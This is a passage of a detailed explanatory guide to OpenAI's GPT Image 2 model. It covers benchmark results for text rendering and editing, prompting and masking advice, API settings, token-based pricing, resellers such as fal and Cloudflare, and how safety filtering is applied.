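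Liang and colleagues suspect automatic prompt enhancement, in which software expands a short prompt before the model draws it and may add its own wording. Baidu's Ernie-Image-Turbo, a different model, had a precision of 0.61 with prompt enhancement on and 0.71 with it off, while recall was 0.86 both times. They report no such comparison for GPT Image 2, so the same cause is plausible there but unproven.

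UltraText Bench would largely miss this problem. Its scoring rules have no separate penalty for extra text, and its prompts specify so much wording that the model is less likely to add its own. The two benchmarks' results are therefore compatible, since GPT Image 2 usually includes the text you request and often adds some that you didn't. The extra text hardly matters on a market stall in the background, but it does on a food label, where it could be an invented ingredient.

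WeGenBench also reports a "sentence accuracy" of 0.57 for GPT Image 2, compared with 0.59 for the best model. This is the share of requested pieces of text that match exactly when read by text-recognition software. The measure is harsh because the software may split a correct line in two, which counts as an error.

No model scored above 0.55 for character accuracy on English app screens. OpenAI's launch press release, quoted by TechCrunch, had listed "small text, iconography, UI elements" among the details GPT Image 2 could now render. Part of the low scores may again come from text the models added, since a convincing app screen needs more labels than a short prompt supplies. For a mock-up, it is worth writing out every button and menu item in the prompt.

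Two other tests often appear in announcements of new image models. CVTG-2K prompts ask for several pieces of text. Text-recognition software reads the result, and the test scores it on matching words and on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the drawn text into the requested text. LongText-Bench uses longer passages in English and Chinese, which a vision-language model transcribes from the image so they can be compared with the requested text. GPT Image 2 doesn't seem to have a published score on either test. Different text benchmarks don't share a common scale, so a rival's 0.95 on LongText-Bench can't be compared directly with GPT Image 2's 99.35 on UltraText Bench.

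### Chinese and other scripts

Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports OpenAI's launch claims about Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Its reporter instead tested the model on a pixel-art cat, a transparent version of the same cat and a four-page manga about it.

For Chinese, the evidence supports OpenAI. On the Extreme prompts, GPT Image 1.5 scored 18.22 at High quality and GPT Image 2 scored 98.61 at Low. Even a fairly unreliable judge would not produce an 80-point difference by accident. But the table doesn't show that GPT Image 2 handles Chinese about as well as English, because the researchers wrote the two sets of prompts separately and the Extreme prompts have less than a third as many characters in Chinese.

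Chinese also needs closer proofreading. The characters 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer, and at menu size the difference may be a pixel or two. Q-Judger scored one of GPT Image 2's Chinese menus 100 for completeness but 10 for accuracy. The dishes and prices form neat rows, but the strokes are so small that a reader has to enlarge the picture to check the wording.

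UltraText Bench and WeGenBench don't test Japanese, Korean, Hindi or Bengali, so they can't confirm OpenAI's claims for those languages, and good results in Chinese don't confirm them either. Hindi and Bengali join consonants into combined shapes and attach vowel signs before, after, above or below them, so a model can draw every part neatly and still produce the wrong word. Anyone who can't read the language should have a fluent reader compare the picture with the original text before it goes to print.

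Translation can also introduce errors. In its guide, OpenAI asks the model to translate the text in an English diagram of a coffee machine into Spanish without changing anything else, and tells users to check for mistranslations and leftover English. As with searched facts, it is safer to check the wording as ordinary text before the model draws it. Longer words may still make the model shrink the lettering or move a line.

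### Counts, grids and charts

GPT Image 2 is very good at following instructions in general. For the other half of WeGenBench, Liang and colleagues turned 2,000 prompts into nearly 18,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is present or has the right colour. GPT Image 2 scored 0.97, tied with Nano Banana 2. A second judge, which rates the picture as a whole, gave it the highest score, 8.95 out of 10. With about nine questions per prompt, a 3% failure rate could mean that roughly one picture in four contains an error.

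Counting and negation were the weakest areas across all models. One prompt describes five mariachi musicians with five different instruments, and GPT Image 2 gave some of them the wrong instrument or left one out. Another specifies a white tennis ball, but GPT Image 2 drew the usual yellow-green one. The instruction "no other text" is a negation, so it may not be reliable on its own, although GPT Image 2 did follow "no other people" in a prompt for a nun reading.

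*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that recent models have improved at typography but still struggle with spatial reasoning, and a timetable needs both. GPT Image 2 scored 99.41 for spatial quality on UltraText Bench, but the benchmark's reference positions come from a grid of only nine cells. They can locate a menu on the left of the picture but are too coarse to show which price belongs beside which dish.

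A prompt for a table or grid should give the number of rows and columns and put each row on its own line. It helps to count the rows in the image before reading them, because a table with a missing row can look tidy. Reading across each row then shows whether a column has slipped down a line, which would put correct times beside the wrong room numbers.

Charts are harder to judge because the labels can be right when the drawing is wrong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that users could make accurate, complex charts and scientific diagrams. UltraText Bench includes dashboards and infographics, but its prompts supply every number as text to copy. The judge rates the lettering and its layout, so a bar chart with perfect labels but wrong bars could get full marks.

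For charts, OpenAI advises putting the real numbers and labels in the prompt, choosing a landscape format for slides, and setting quality to high if there are axes, legends or footnotes. Its own example, a slide about a start-up's market, only partly follows this advice. The prompt gives figures for the total market ($42 billion), the part the company could serve ($8.7 billion) and the part it could win ($340 million). But it also requests a bar chart of growth from 2021 to 2026 with "a subtle upward trend" and gives no values for the bars, so the model has to make up their heights. OpenAI warns that the figures in the prompt are fictional and tells users to check any extra percentage the model adds.

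You can check a simple chart with a ruler. If the bars start at zero, their heights should have the same ratios as their values, so a bar for $8.7 billion should be about 21% as tall as one for $42 billion. Circles are trickier because people may compare their areas. For the areas to match the figures on OpenAI's slide, the middle circle should be about 46% as wide as the outer one, and the smallest only 9%, which leaves little room for a label. A model will probably draw the smallest circle bigger if that makes the slide more attractive. If the values matter, it's better to make the chart in a spreadsheet and use GPT Image 2 for the design around it.

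The arrows in a diagram can be wrong even if every label is spelled correctly. OpenAI's example for a biology class lists the eight molecules to label, from glucose to water, and the three stages to connect. A good way to check the result is to turn each arrow into a sentence, such as "glycolysis turns glucose into pyruvate", and look up any you aren't sure of.

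## Editing images and keeping subjects the same

When editing an image, the model can fail to make the requested change, which is easy to see, or it can make the change but also alter something else. Someone who asks for a new jacket will look at the jacket and may not notice that the wearer's nose is now narrower.

### Writing an edit request

Suppose a café owner has a photo of a waitress at the counter and another of a green apron, and wants to see her wearing it. The owner uploads both photos and writes:

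> Image 1 is the photo to edit. Image 2 is a reference for the apron only. Dress the woman in image 1 in the apron from image 2. Change nothing else. Keep her face, expression, hair, skin tone, hands and pose, the six jars on the shelf, the camera angle, the framing, and the photo's colours and contrast. Light the apron from the left, like the rest of the photo. Add no text, logos or jewellery.

OpenAI recommends numbering each reference image and stating its purpose, such as subject, style, clothing or background. If an image has no stated purpose, the model may copy the wrong parts of it, such as the background of the apron photo. The list of things to keep is as long as the one in OpenAI's own sample prompt for changing a woman's clothes.

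If the apron comes out too long, the owner sends the result back, asks for that one correction and repeats the list. Because each round makes only one change, the owner can easily tell which request caused a problem. The owner should compare each version with the original photo as well as the previous version, because several tiny changes can add up to a different face. Two good ways to compare are flicking between the pictures at the same size and using the "difference" setting in photo software, which turns identical pixels black.

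GPT Image 1 had a setting for how closely it followed the details of an uploaded picture. GPT Image 2 always uses the high setting, so users can't fix a changed face by raising it.

When developers edit an image through a chat model, that model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide. The rewrite may leave out some of the things the developer asked to keep, but the API returns the rewritten prompt, and developers can check it there. The chat model may also generate a new image instead of editing the existing one, unless the developer sets the action to "edit".

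### Masks and pasting back

A mask is a second image that marks the area to change. OpenAI's example uses a mask over part of a swimming pool and a prompt to add a flamingo there. The mask must have the same dimensions and format as the original image and include an alpha channel, which stores the transparency of each pixel. If there are several input images, the mask applies to the first.

Unlike a selection in older photo software, a mask for a GPT Image model doesn't guarantee that the pixels outside it stay unchanged. OpenAI describes masking as "entirely prompt-based" and warns that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. The company hasn't explained how the model draws an edit, but the warning would make sense if the model redraws the whole picture and treats the mask as one more instruction. In that case, the jars on the café shelf would be redrawn too, even if they closely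 matched the originals.

If part of a picture has to stay identical, OpenAI's advice is to paste the approved edit into the original. Photo software does this for each pixel:

final = m × edited + (1 − m) × original

Here m is 1 inside the area to change, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along a soft edge. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays exactly the same, as long as the user saves the file in a lossless format such as PNG.

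This works for an apron but not for turning a summer street into a snowy evening, where every pixel should change. It also fails if the model has shifted the picture slightly, because the edges no longer meet. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with misalignment in image-editing training data made with GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 by using software that finds matching points in the before and after pictures and warps one to fit the other.

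### Faces

Faces are the hardest part to keep the same, because people notice differences in a familiar face that they would miss in an object. GPT Image 2 preserves faces much better than GPT Image 1.5. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026), a study of generating pictures of a particular person, gives GPT Image 2 a score of 0.85 for facial similarity to the reference person, compared with 0.33 for the older model. Their scores for whole-person likeness were almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.92, so the older model apparently kept the person's general appearance but not their face.

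The score is weak evidence of whether a friend would accept the likeness, and a model could probably raise it by copying the reference photo's angle and expression. It also doesn't cover what happens when someone edits the same picture repeatedly.

### Several rounds of editing

Identity drift is the gradual change of a person or object over repeated edits. It can happen even when the model follows every instruction. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows an example from another model, in which a chef starts to change at the first edit and looks like someone else by the tenth. Picture quality can also worsen, and the same study found coloured speckles, broken textures and fading contrast.

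Most tests are too short to detect this. *ACEdit* (2026) lists several that chain only three to five edits, and one with a stated maximum of 16, though only 9 of its 260 sequences reach ten.

Chen and colleagues' longer test has 100 sequences of eight edits each. An AI judge scores each result from 0 to 10 for following the latest instruction and for content consistency, or how well the picture keeps everything that no instruction so far has asked to change. Separate software rates picture quality from 0 to 5.

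| Model | Instruction, edit 1 → 8 | Consistency, edit 1 → 8 | Quality, edit 1 → 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 → 8.83 | 9.79 → 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 → 7.99 | 9.58 → 6.80 | 4.19 → 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 → 7.11 | 8.72 → 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 → 6.38 | 9.60 → 4.52 | 4.27 → 3.75 |

GPT Image 2 had the lowest consistency of the four after a single edit, so its trouble isn't only a matter of long sequences.

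The later scores make the pictures look worse than they are because of a rule in the test. If either of the judge's marks falls below 6, the sequence fails and both marks are zero for every later edit. The average consistency score of 5.81 at the eighth edit therefore includes zeros from failed sequences. Because no mark can exceed 10, the average instruction score of 7.11 means that at least 71% of the sequences were still running at that point, so at most 29% had failed. The sequences still running had an average consistency of at most 5.81 / 0.711, or about 8.2, down from the starting average of 8.72.

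Chen and colleagues' two results on picture quality don't quite agree. GPT Image 2 barely declined in the table above, but it fell from 4.28 to 3.83 in a larger run of 5,000 sequences. It still lost less than Nano Banana 2 (4.32 to 3.70) and Seedream (4.30 to 3.51). In one example from these runs, specks appear on the ground around a car by the fourth edit.

GPT Image 2 did better when the instructions were vague. In a test with four edits per sequence, the first request was explicit and the later ones were brief, such as asking for longer flower stems and then longer ones again. After the fourth edit, GPT Image 2 scored highest of the ten models, with 7.72 for following instructions and 8.20 for consistency. Nano Banana Pro scored 6.42 and 7.08.

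Following OpenAI's advice to change one thing at a time can lower image quality, because every round sends the picture through the model again. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this loss by asking for four successive stages in one picture, as a two-by-two grid. Two grids covered eight edits, and quality stayed between 4.27 and 4.30, although they also discarded failed grids. A sensible compromise for the café owner is to use single changes to find wording that works, then return to the original photo and ask for all the changes at once.

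### RISEBench and edits that need reasoning

Some edits require the model to work out what the result should look like. RISEBench contains 360 of these, in four groups: time (what a scene looks like hours later), cause (what happens to an object after some event), space (the same scene from another viewpoint) and logic (solving a puzzle in the picture). An AI judge scores each result from 1 to 5 on instruction reasoning (whether the model worked out the right result), appearance consistency (whether it left the rest of the image alone) and visual plausibility (whether it drew the changed part convincingly). An edit counts as solved only if it scores 5 on all three.

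Bian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Gen*, published these scores in June:

| | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reasoning | 73.8 | 69.7 | 77.0 |
| Appearance consistency | 89.3 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| Visual plausibility | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Time, % solved | 45.9 | 57.6 | 43.5 |
| Cause, % solved | 66.7 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Space, % solved | 50.0 | 62.0 | 48.0 |
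| Logic, % solved | 34.1 | 21.2 | 37.6 |
| Overall, % solved | 49.4 | 51.4 | 48.3 |

Surprisingly, the older model came out on top. GPT Image 2 was better at working out the answer but worse at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a correct answer with 4 out of 5 for consistency counts as a failure. GPT Image 2 solved 15 more of the cause and logic problems than its predecessor, but 22 fewer of the time and space problems.

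The overall gap is also tiny. The percentages correspond to 178 solved edits for GPT Image 2, 185 for GPT Image 1.5 and 174 for Nano Banana Pro, and these differences could easily be chance. Bian and colleagues name GPT-4.1 as their judge but don't say how they ran GPT Image 2 or at what quality setting.

In October, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RISEBench++, a larger version of RISEBench from the same team. It ranks the two OpenAI models in the opposite order from RISEBench. The new version uses 1,000 problems, newer judges and each company's official API, and adds "hybrid" problems that chain three to five instructions.

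| % solved, English prompts | Space | Logic | Hybrid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 64.0 | 27.0 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 51.5 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT Image 2 | 60.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 56.5 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 39.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 40.6 |

GPT Image 2 solved 72 more problems than GPT Image 1.5, 42 of them spatial, the category where it had trailed most in June. Nobody has explained the reversal, though the two tests used different problems, a different judge and perhaps different settings. The October result deserves more weight because the gap is too large to be due to chance and the researchers say how they got the images. It suggests that GPT Image 2 improved on its predecessor but was behind Nano Banana Pro.

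Yang and colleagues used the API, so their scores are for the image model, not ChatGPT's Thinking mode, which might do better. Their own experiment shows how much planning can help. FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a freely available model, solved 12.9% of the problems alone and 48.0% as part of a system in which a language model first worked out the result and another model checked the picture. Some of that gain came from ordinary drawing tools, which can move a puzzle piece without changing any other pixel.

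Users can do the planning themselves by working out the result they want and describing it. For example, they can ask for a candle half as tall, with wax pooled around the base, instead of "this candle three hours later".

### Did Images 2.5 fix this?

OpenAI said when it released Images 2.5 in September that the model was better at keeping subjects recognisable, changing only what the user asked for and maintaining quality over many edits. These are the weaknesses described above. The company illustrated its claims with videos of edited pictures but gave no test scores.

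RISEBench++ partly tests OpenAI's claim. Sunburst, the slower of the two 2.5 models in the API, solved 8.8 percentage points more of the problems than GPT Image 2 and had the best appearance consistency of all the models tested. Flare, which OpenAI calls the default choice for most applications, did no better than GPT Image 2, even on the hybrid problems. Flare's result doesn't quite refute OpenAI's claim, because a model can preserve a picture perfectly and still fail a problem by getting the puzzle wrong.

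Chen and colleagues' eight-edit test didn't include either 2.5 model, so no one seems to have independently checked the claim about long sequences yet. OpenAI's prompting guide for 2.5 is more cautious than the announcement, and warns that repeated edits "can still change details you intended to preserve".

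## Using the API and estimating the cost

ChatGPT sets most image options automatically, and its users pay a flat subscription or nothing. Developers using the API choose the settings themselves and pay for every attempt, including the ones they discard.

OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT Image 2 on 10 November 2026 and will shut it down on 10 February 2027. It recommends the 2.6 models as replacements. The prices and limits below apply to software that uses GPT Image 2 until the shutdown, and they also help estimate what existing pictures cost to make.

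### The Image API and the Responses API

The Image API has two endpoints, which are the addresses that receive requests. One, `v1/images/generations`, draws a picture from a prompt, and the other, `v1/images/edits`, changes pictures that the developer supplies. Each request stands alone. The picture comes back as base64, a way of writing a file as text, and the developer's software turns it back into an image. In Python, a request can be this short:

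```python
result = client.images.generate(
    model="gpt-image-2",
    prompt="A woodcut of a harbour at low tide, no lettering",
    size="1536x1024",
    quality="medium",
)
```

With the Responses API, the developer sends a message to a language model and lists the tools it may use. The language model decides whether to call the image tool and, if it does, writes the prompt for the image model. If the user then asks for a change, such as a darker sky, the developer can refer to the previous response by its ID instead of sending the picture again.

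```python
response = client.responses.create(
    model="gpt-6.1-sol",
    input="Look up the museum's opening hours and make a poster.",
    tools=[
        {"type": "web_search"},
        {"type": "image_generation", "model": "gpt-image-2"},
    ],
)
```

OpenAI recommends the Image API for a single picture from one prompt and the Responses API for editing in conversation.

Neither route has a switch called "Thinking". In its developer announcement, OpenAI attributed the research and self-checking to using the model "with reasoning models". A developer in the thread asked whether that meant giving a reasoning model the image tool, and another developer replied that it must. That is probably right, but the API may not reproduce ChatGPT's Thinking mode exactly, because OpenAI may give ChatGPT instructions that developers can't see.

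| Thinking feature | Image API | Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a long document | No, only a prompt and images | Yes, the language model reads it |
| Web search | No | Yes, if the developer adds the search tool |
| Planning | No separate planning step | The language model can plan before it writes the image prompt |
| Checking the result | The developer has to arrange it | The language model can inspect the picture if asked |
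| Up to eight matching images | No, `n` returns separate attempts at one prompt | No single setting, but earlier pages can stay in the conversation |

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the API's search tool has been able to return pictures since 9 June. OpenAI suggests using it for product photos, landmarks and visual references.

### Settings and sizes

GPT Image 2 takes these main settings:

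| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| `quality` | low, medium, high or auto (the default) |
| `size` | width × height, or auto (the default) |
| `output_format` | PNG (the default), JPEG or WebP |
| `output_compression` | 0–100%, for JPEG and WebP only |
| `background` | opaque, auto or, in preview, transparent |
| `n` | the number of attempts, 1 by default |
| `moderation` | auto (the default) or low |

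Much of the advice about transparency is out of date. GPT Image 2 launched without transparent backgrounds, but OpenAI added them in preview on 20 August. They work only with PNG and WebP, because JPEG files can't store transparency.

A custom size has to meet four conditions, according to OpenAI:

- Both sides are multiples of 16 pixels.
- Neither side is longer than 3,840 pixels.
- The long side is at most three times the short side.
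- The picture has between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels in total.

The first condition rules out 1920×1080, the most common screen size, because 1,080 is not a multiple of 16. A developer can request 1920×1088 and crop eight rows of pixels. The lower limit on total pixels rules out small icons, so a developer who wants a 512×512 picture has to generate a larger one and shrink it. Both 3840×2160 (4K) and 2880×2880 have exactly the maximum number of pixels.

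The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0; Available to all ChatGPT and Codex users* reports that API output above 2K was in beta at launch and could be inconsistent. The 2K limit is imprecise because OpenAI uses the label for both 2048×1152 and 2048×2048, and the square has almost twice as many pixels. OpenAI gives a more exact limit for Images 2.5, calling anything above 2560×1440 experimental. That seems a reasonable limit for GPT Image 2 as well.

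Complex prompts can take up to two minutes, so software with a 30-second timeout will drop some requests before the image is finished. OpenAI also says that JPEG is faster than PNG and that square images are usually the fastest to generate.

GPT Image 2 may not support streaming, in which the API sends up to three unfinished versions of an image before the final one, at 100 output tokens per version. OpenAI's general guide describes this feature, but the model's reference page, *GPT-Image-2*, lists streaming as unsupported. The two pages may refer to different kinds of streaming, and a test request would show whether the unfinished versions are available.

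### Versions, rate limits and verification

Developers can request the model as `gpt-image-2` or by its dated version, `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`. OpenAI calls dated versions snapshots and offers them to keep a model's behaviour the same. GPT Image 2 has only had one snapshot, so both names lead to the same model, and both will stop working on the same day. OpenAI also added transparent backgrounds to both, so using the snapshot doesn't keep every feature unchanged.

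OpenAI limits how much each customer can generate per minute. In October it reduced its usage tiers from five to three, and customers move up automatically as they buy more credit.

| Tier | Tokens per minute | Images per minute | Shortest time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | no access | no access | – |
| Build | 250,000 | 20 | 50 minutes |
| Launch | 3,000,000 | 150 | about 7 minutes |
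| Grow | 8,000,000 | 250 | 4 minutes |

The last column is calculated by simple division, using only the image limit. These limits are generous for a designer but tight for a popular app. In the launch thread, one developer complained that Google allowed them 5,000 requests a minute for Nano Banana 2, twenty times OpenAI's top limit.

OpenAI may also ask an organisation to verify itself before it can use GPT Image models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check, which can require the legal name, address, registration number and official documents, and an identity check, which requires an original, physical government ID and possibly a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which could be awkward for a freelancer with several clients. OpenAI's staff can't override a failed result, so it makes sense to verify before promising a launch date.

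### How OpenAI counts image tokens

OpenAI's standard prices for GPT Image 2 are $30 per million output image tokens, $8 per million input image tokens and $5 per million input text tokens. Batch jobs, which suit work that can wait, cost half as much, at $15, $4 and $2.50 respectively.

The number of tokens a picture will use is hard to predict. On launch day, a developer tried several sizes in OpenAI's online calculator and posted the results in *Livestream starting now* (2026). At high quality, a 1024×1024 picture came to 7,024 tokens and a 1536×1024 picture to 5,488, although the second has 50% more pixels. The developer wondered whether this was a mistake.

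The larger picture's lower token count doesn't seem to be a mistake. OpenAI's price table lists $0.211 for the square picture and $0.165 for the larger one, which matches those token counts. OpenAI also notes that a larger non-square picture can use fewer tokens than a smaller or square one.

OpenAI doesn't explain why, but another forum post, *Gpt-image-2 output pricing calculator*, works out a formula that reproduces the numbers. Let q be 16 for low quality, 48 for medium and 96 for high. Then

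s = q × short side / long side, rounded to the nearest whole number

tokens = q × s × (2,000,000 + width × height) / 4,000,000, rounded up

The product q × s behaves like a grid laid over the picture. At high quality, a square gets a grid of 96 × 96, or 9,216 cells. A 1536×1024 picture gets 96 × 64, or 6,144, which is a third fewer. The last part of the formula then adjusts for size:

1024×1024: 9,216 × 3,048,576 / 4,000,000 = 7,024 tokens

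1536×1024: 6,144 × 3,572,864 / 4,000,000 = 5,488 tokens

The extra pixels raise the second factor by only 17%, which doesn't make up for the smaller grid. Because the 2,000,000 is fixed, small pictures are never very cheap.

This is reverse engineering, so OpenAI could change the calculation without notice. Still, the formula reproduces all four token counts from the launch-day post and all of OpenAI's published prices for GPT Image 2. The prices that fal, a company that resells access to AI models, lists for six sizes never differ from it by more than a tenth of a cent. It gives these output costs:

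| Size | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×768 | $0.004 | $0.036 | $0.144 |
| 1024×1024 | $0.006 | $0.053 | $0.211 |
| 1536×1024 | $0.005 | $0.041 | $0.165 |
| 2048×2048 | $0.012 | $0.107 | $0.428 |
| 3840×2160 | $0.011 | $0.100 | $0.400 |
| 2880×2880 | $0.020 | $0.178 | $0.712 |

A 4K landscape picture costs slightly less than a 2048×2048 square, which has half as many pixels. The largest square costs the most, at 71 cents.

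A developer can also use the formula to save tiny amounts. At medium quality, for instance, a 1216×1200 image uses 1,951 tokens, while a 1200×1200 image uses 1,982. The difference is less than a tenth of a cent per image, so it hardly matters below tens of thousands of images. The choice between a square and a landscape format affects the cost far more.

The developer who noticed the odd prices also asked whether the cheaper, larger picture was worse, but there is no published answer. A high-quality square has one token for every 149 pixels, and a 4K picture has one for every 622. If tokens carry the detail, the 4K version should have less detail per pixel, but OpenAI could also add detail in a step it doesn't bill for. For small print, it is worth generating the same page at both sizes and comparing the letters before paying for 4K.

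### The price of 1,000 usable pictures

Suppose a shop needs 1,000 square pictures for its website, and each prompt is 200 text tokens. The prompt adds $0.001, bringing the cost of one attempt to about $0.007 at low quality, $0.054 at medium and $0.212 at high.

Some pictures will have a wrong label or an extra hand. To get 1,000 usable pictures, the shop needs an average of 1,250 attempts if 80% are usable, and 2,000 if half are.

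| Quality | All usable | 80% usable | 50% usable | 80% usable, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $7 | $9 | $14 | $4 |
| Medium | $54 | $67 | $107 | $34 |
| High | $212 | $265 | $423 | $132 |

The acceptance rates are invented, and real ones would probably differ between quality levels. But one high-quality attempt costs as much as about 31 low-quality ones, so the difference in acceptance would have to be huge to outweigh that gap.

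Low quality loses much of its price advantage once someone has to check the pictures. If the checker earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each picture, every attempt costs another 17 cents. For 1,250 attempts that comes to $208, far more than the $67 for generating them at medium quality. If 90% of high-quality pictures are usable, each usable one costs 42 cents, including checking. Medium quality costs less per usable picture if more than 52% of its pictures are usable, and low quality does if more than 41% are.

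The shop can find its real acceptance rates with a trial of fifty pictures at each quality level, which would cost about $14 in total. The low setting may do better than its name suggests, since GPT Image 2 got its near-perfect text scores on *UltraText Bench* at that setting.

Edits are harder to price because the input images also cost money. GPT Image 2 always processes them at high fidelity, so the developer can't choose a cheaper input setting. Reference images totaling 3,000 tokens, a hypothetical but plausible figure, would add 2.4 cents. That is small compared with 21 cents for a high-quality output, but four times the price of a low-quality one. The API reports the tokens used with each response, so a few test edits will give better numbers than any estimate.

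Automatic retries can also waste money. OpenAI advises retrying after temporary server failures and rate-limit errors, waiting longer before each attempt, but not after errors that require a different prompt or picture. Since July, organisations have been able to set a hard monthly spending limit, after which the API refuses further requests. This is a sensible precaution for a shop running a large job overnight.

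### What a language model adds to the bill

With the Responses API, the developer also pays for the language model. For the earlier museum poster, made at high quality in the 1024×1536 portrait format, the language model might process 10,000 tokens of exhibition plan and search results and generate 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning.

| Item | With GPT-6.1 Sol | With GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
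| Reading 10,000 tokens | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Writing 2,000 tokens | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| One web search | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Drawing the poster | $0.165 | $0.165 |
| Total | about $0.21 | about $0.37 |

These are OpenAI's September prices for two of its language models, and the token counts are again invented. With Astra, the research costs more than the drawing. At low quality, the drawing would cost half a cent, and either language model would account for nearly all of the total cost. A developer making 1,000 posters for the same museum should therefore look up the opening hours once and send the finished prompts through the Image API.

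For GPT Image 2, OpenAI can charge a lower "cached" rate for repeated input, but only in the Responses API. The cached rate for image input is $2 per million tokens instead of $8. OpenAI says the token report in the response doesn't include cached image input, so developers can see the saving only in their billing.

### Images inside Codex

Codex users can generate images without paying per token through an API account. According to eWeek, the feature is meant for making and revising visuals as part of a larger job, such as building an app.

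This access doesn't extend to the Image API. In the launch thread, a developer who had used a Codex plan to connect another program to GPT Image 2 reported that the plan's login worked only with Codex's own version of the Responses endpoint, and that the image endpoints rejected it. So someone building a website can use a Codex plan to make pictures for it, but a website that generates pictures for its visitors needs a paid API account.

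Since 28 October, eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 a month in free API credit, according to OpenAI. The full amount would pay for about 2,370 high-quality square images.

### fal, Cloudflare and other resellers

Some developers use GPT Image 2 through other companies, usually because they already have an account there or want models from several makers in one place. fal and Cloudflare both charge OpenAI's standard token rates, so the main differences are in the settings.

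fal has two endpoints, `openai/gpt-image-2` for new pictures and `openai/gpt-image-2/edit` for edits, as fal's *How to Use GPT Image 2 in 2026?* (2026) explains. fal's *GPT Image 2 API* lists the settings for the first, and Cloudflare's *GPT Image 2* covers both new pictures and edits.

| | OpenAI's Image API | fal | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | any that meets the four conditions | the same, plus named presets | 1024×1024, 1024×1536, 1536×1024 or auto |
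| Default quality | auto | high | not listed |
| Images per request | set with `n` | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Transparent background | in preview | no setting listed | setting listed, but described as unsupported |
| Moderation setting | auto or low | none listed | none listed |
| Result | image data | a link to the file | a link to the file |

fal's default quality is the easiest way to overspend. A developer who leaves out both size and quality gets a 1024×768 picture at high quality for 14.5 cents, when medium would have cost 3.7. fal's presets also need care. Three of them (512×512, 576×1024 and 1024×576) have fewer pixels than fal's own stated minimum, and the 1920×1080 in its example of a custom size isn't a multiple of 16. fal may adjust these sizes before it sends the request, so developers should check the dimensions of what comes back.

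In return, fal can queue requests and notify the developer's server when a picture is ready, which is useful when a picture may take two minutes. It stores the result and returns a link, so the developer doesn't have to decode anything. It also keeps the picture in the request history unless the developer turns on `sync_mode`, which matters when working with customers' photos. Cloudflare labels its service "zero data retention", meaning it doesn't keep the content of requests.

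fal overstates what its masks can do. fal promises that pixels outside the masked area stay untouched, a guarantee that OpenAI itself doesn't give.

Cloudflare's more limited version accepts up to 16 input images for an edit but doesn't offer 4K or wide banners. Cloudflare recommends GPT Image 1.5 for transparent pictures, but OpenAI set a shutdown date of 1 December 2026 for that model.

Some resellers price images differently from OpenAI. Magnific's *OpenAI GPT Image 2* lists a base price for each quality level and multiplies it by a factor for resolution, so a 4K image costs three times as much as a 1K image. At OpenAI, a 3840×2160 image costs 1.9 times as much as a 1024×1024 one. The charges in Segmind's *GPT Image 2 Pricing* (2026) look like OpenAI's prices rounded up to the next cent. If Segmind does bill this way, rounding adds little to the price of a high-quality image ($0.22 instead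 of $0.211) but raises the price of a low-quality square from $0.006 to $0.01.

Design products hide most of this. The online design company Canva announced at launch that the model was coming to Canva AI 2.0, The Tech Outlook reported. The company behind such a product usually chooses the quality, size and hidden instructions. A poor picture from Canva is therefore weak evidence about GPT Image 2, because Canva may have chosen a cheaper setting or rewritten the prompt.

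### Who applies the safety filters

OpenAI filters all prompts and generated pictures in its API. Using a reseller shouldn't bypass these filters, because OpenAI hasn't released GPT Image 2 for other companies to run themselves. Cloudflare says it sends edits to OpenAI's endpoint, and fal lets customers route requests through their own OpenAI account.

A reseller can still affect what gets through by adding its own filter before or after OpenAI's, so a prompt that works in one place may fail in another. It can also choose for its customers between OpenAI's standard filtering and the less restrictive "low" setting. Segmind lists moderation among its settings, but customers of fal and Cloudflare don't get that choice and can't easily tell which level applies.

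Resellers may also drop information passing between developers and OpenAI. When OpenAI blocks a request, its error message can include a broad category, such as violence or harassment, and whether the problem was in the prompt or the finished picture. If a reseller passes on only "request failed", the developer has to guess what to change. OpenAI also recommends, but doesn't require, that apps send it a scrambled ID for each user. Without those IDs, OpenAI may be unable to tell an abusive customer from others using the same reseller's account.

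## What the safety filters block and what they miss

OpenAI forbids some kinds of images, such as sexual deepfakes of real people, and uses automatic filters to stop GPT Image 2 from delivering them. The filters catch most forbidden images in OpenAI's own tests, but the company hasn't published how often they also block harmless ones.

### The checks on each request

The first filter applies to the prompt. OpenAI says classifiers (models that sort items into categories) check each request before image generation starts and block it if it seems to break the rules.

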